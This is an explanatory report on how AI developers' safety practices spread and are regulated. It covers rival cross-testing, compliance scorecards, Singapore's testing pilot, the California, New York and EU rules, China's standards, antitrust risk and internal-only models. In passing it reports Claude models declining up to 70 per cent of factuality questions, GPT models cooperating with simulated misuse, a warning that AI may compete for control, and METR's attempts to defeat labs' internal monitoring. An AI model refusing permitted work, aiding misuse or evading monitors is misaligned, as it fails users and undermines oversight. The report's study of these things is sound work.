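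### Testing a rival's models

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than the Claude models did, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models overall.

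A rival is a useful tester because it has different blind spots and no reason to overlook faults. But these models were already on sale, so the results could not have delayed their release. No other pair of leading developers appears to have published a similar exercise. A company that takes part reveals its faults to customers and gains little that it could not buy from a paid evaluator. Commercial rivalry also gets in the way. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaching its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

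### What scorecards can show

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

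The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places, and earlier signatories tended to score higher. This fits the finding that firms that adopted long-term pay plans late were less likely to put them into effect. But the early signatories were mostly the leading developers, which had more staff for safety work and more reason to do it.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and zeros for 11 of the 16. This commitment had three indicators, so the other five companies must have earned about eight of the 48 available points between them. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may have had excellent security that it did not publicise, or few valuable weights to protect, and the White House had set up no way to find out. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories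 publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they had done for each commitment. The report would also say whether they would have done it anyway, which is close to asking each follower to estimate the spillover.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent scorecard relies on a panel of seven experts. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, the panel gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and none of the other five companies reached 0.9. Reviewers said all four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

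The institute based these grades on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, and it could not verify the companies' claims. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The institute campaigns for that position, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with it.

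### Singapore's demonstration of testing

In February 2025, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the government-backed AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to demonstrate AI testing. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs tested finished applications, such as tools that summarise documents or answer customers' questions, instead of the underlying models.

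The organisers published a report and case studies that May. They advised companies to decide which failures matter most in their own setting, to expect to create their own test data, and to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They also warned that using one AI model to mark another's answers takes skill and caution. This advice would help a follower more than a badge would, because it describes the work and its difficulties.

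In July 2025 the pilot became an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and Singapore has also drafted a starter kit of tests for common risks. Both should lower c, the cost of a safety routine, for companies outside the pilot. But the pilot's participants were volunteers who already wanted to test, and there seems to be no public count of companies outside the scheme that have adopted its methods.

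### From promises to legal duties

Lawmakers have made some of the companies' voluntary practices mandatory, as the FAA did with airlines' safety management systems. California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the requirements, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet them.

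| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Companies publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
| Officials receive | Reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and its updates, reports on models and reports of serious incidents |
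| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. California's maximum is much smaller, at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company that the fullest duties cover, so it probably deters companies mainly by embarrassing them.

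The American laws leave the most important decisions to developers, who still choose their own thresholds and decide how much risk is acceptable. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that such laws make companies enforce limits they set themselves, while safety normally means keeping risk to a level that society tolerates. A practical defence of this approach is that officials may not yet know enough to set good thresholds, and a bad threshold is hard to change once it is written into law.

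A law that punishes companies for breaking safety promises can also discourage them from making such promises. California can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its own framework. If a company is considering promising an extra yearly test and sees a 10 per cent chance of missing it in any year, the promise adds up to $100,000 a year in expected fines. The company can avoid them by not making the promise. The European code limits this effect because it specifies much of what a framework must contain and names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code appeared in July 2025. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act.

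The rules on outside evaluators also differ. California requires a company to describe how far outsiders were involved in its testing, and the company could answer that they were not. The European code requires a company to have independent evaluators test its model and to give them adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It makes exceptions if the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or if the company cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

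Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. Its SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's pay may not depend on the result, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These audits should be far better than scorecards at revealing companies that comply only on paper. But the auditor will check only whether the company followed its own framework, and ISO 14001 audits have the same limit.

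The laws are also weak on revisions. Zhu points out that California requires a company to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days, and signatories to the European code must send officials each update, but neither rule makes the company list every change. Anthropic goes further with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and since version 2.2 has published a marked-up copy of each new version showing every change to the text. This takes almost no effort, yet none of the other 11 developers does it, probably because a company gains little by making it easier to see where it has weakened its commitments. Anthropic has been less open with the separate framework it wrote to comply with the new laws. It lists the changes between four versions but has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the list.

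The strongest government action of 2026 did not depend on any of these frameworks. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July. Officials had earlier used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models over concerns about cyberattacks. Rivals can learn from these cases that the government may hold back a powerful model, but not which safeguards would persuade it to allow a release.

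### China's route through standards

In China, the state writes the shared guidance, and companies copy from that instead of from each other. Cybersecurity authorities first published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and have revised it every September since. The framework has no penalties of its own. It sorts risks into types and recommends measures for developers and users. Singhal notes that the 2025 edition goes further than its American and European counterparts by warning that future systems may compete with humanity for control.

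A Chinese standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Developers use these requirements to prepare for China's compulsory security assessment, which deals mainly with content. The requirements include numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Under American and European laws, companies set their own pass marks.

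This approach can reach every company quickly because each one needs permission to operate. It also gives them less reason to publish anything. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rely entirely on government guidance, which a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. The companies may do more than they publish, but neither foreign rivals nor the Chinese public can tell.

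### Slowing down and antitrust law

A company can copy a published practice without speaking to its rivals, but slowing development together is legally riskier. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. American law generally allows competitors to act alike if each decides independently, so the case may depend on whether a court sees the public statements as an agreement.

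Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would probably be enough for the practices described above. Regulators could confirm that companies may exchange test methods, incident reports and ways of breaking filters, none of which requires discussing prices or release dates. Guidance would do less for a joint slowdown, which deliberately delays products that customers want. An exemption could allow a slowdown, but it could also protect companies that only wanted less competition.

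A law that applied the same limits to every developer would avoid the problem, because no company would need a promise from its rivals. Companies could also lobby for the law together, which American courts generally protect. Until such a law passes, a company that calls for restraint risks being sued. Even a failed lawsuit may make executives say less about safety in public, as the fear of lawsuits once made airlines reluctant to collect flight data.

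### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Keeping a model for internal use would leave rivals with much less to copy. Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, and researchers can try to break a model's filters only if they have access to it. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the state keeps these confidential, so officials might learn of a good safety routine that competitors never hear about.

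Outside testing often comes late as well. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Tests tied to a release date will miss more of the danger if companies use models internally for longer before releasing them, or never release them. METR's attempts to defeat the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI were not tied to a release date, and METR published accounts of both, so other companies can look for the same weaknesses in their own systems.
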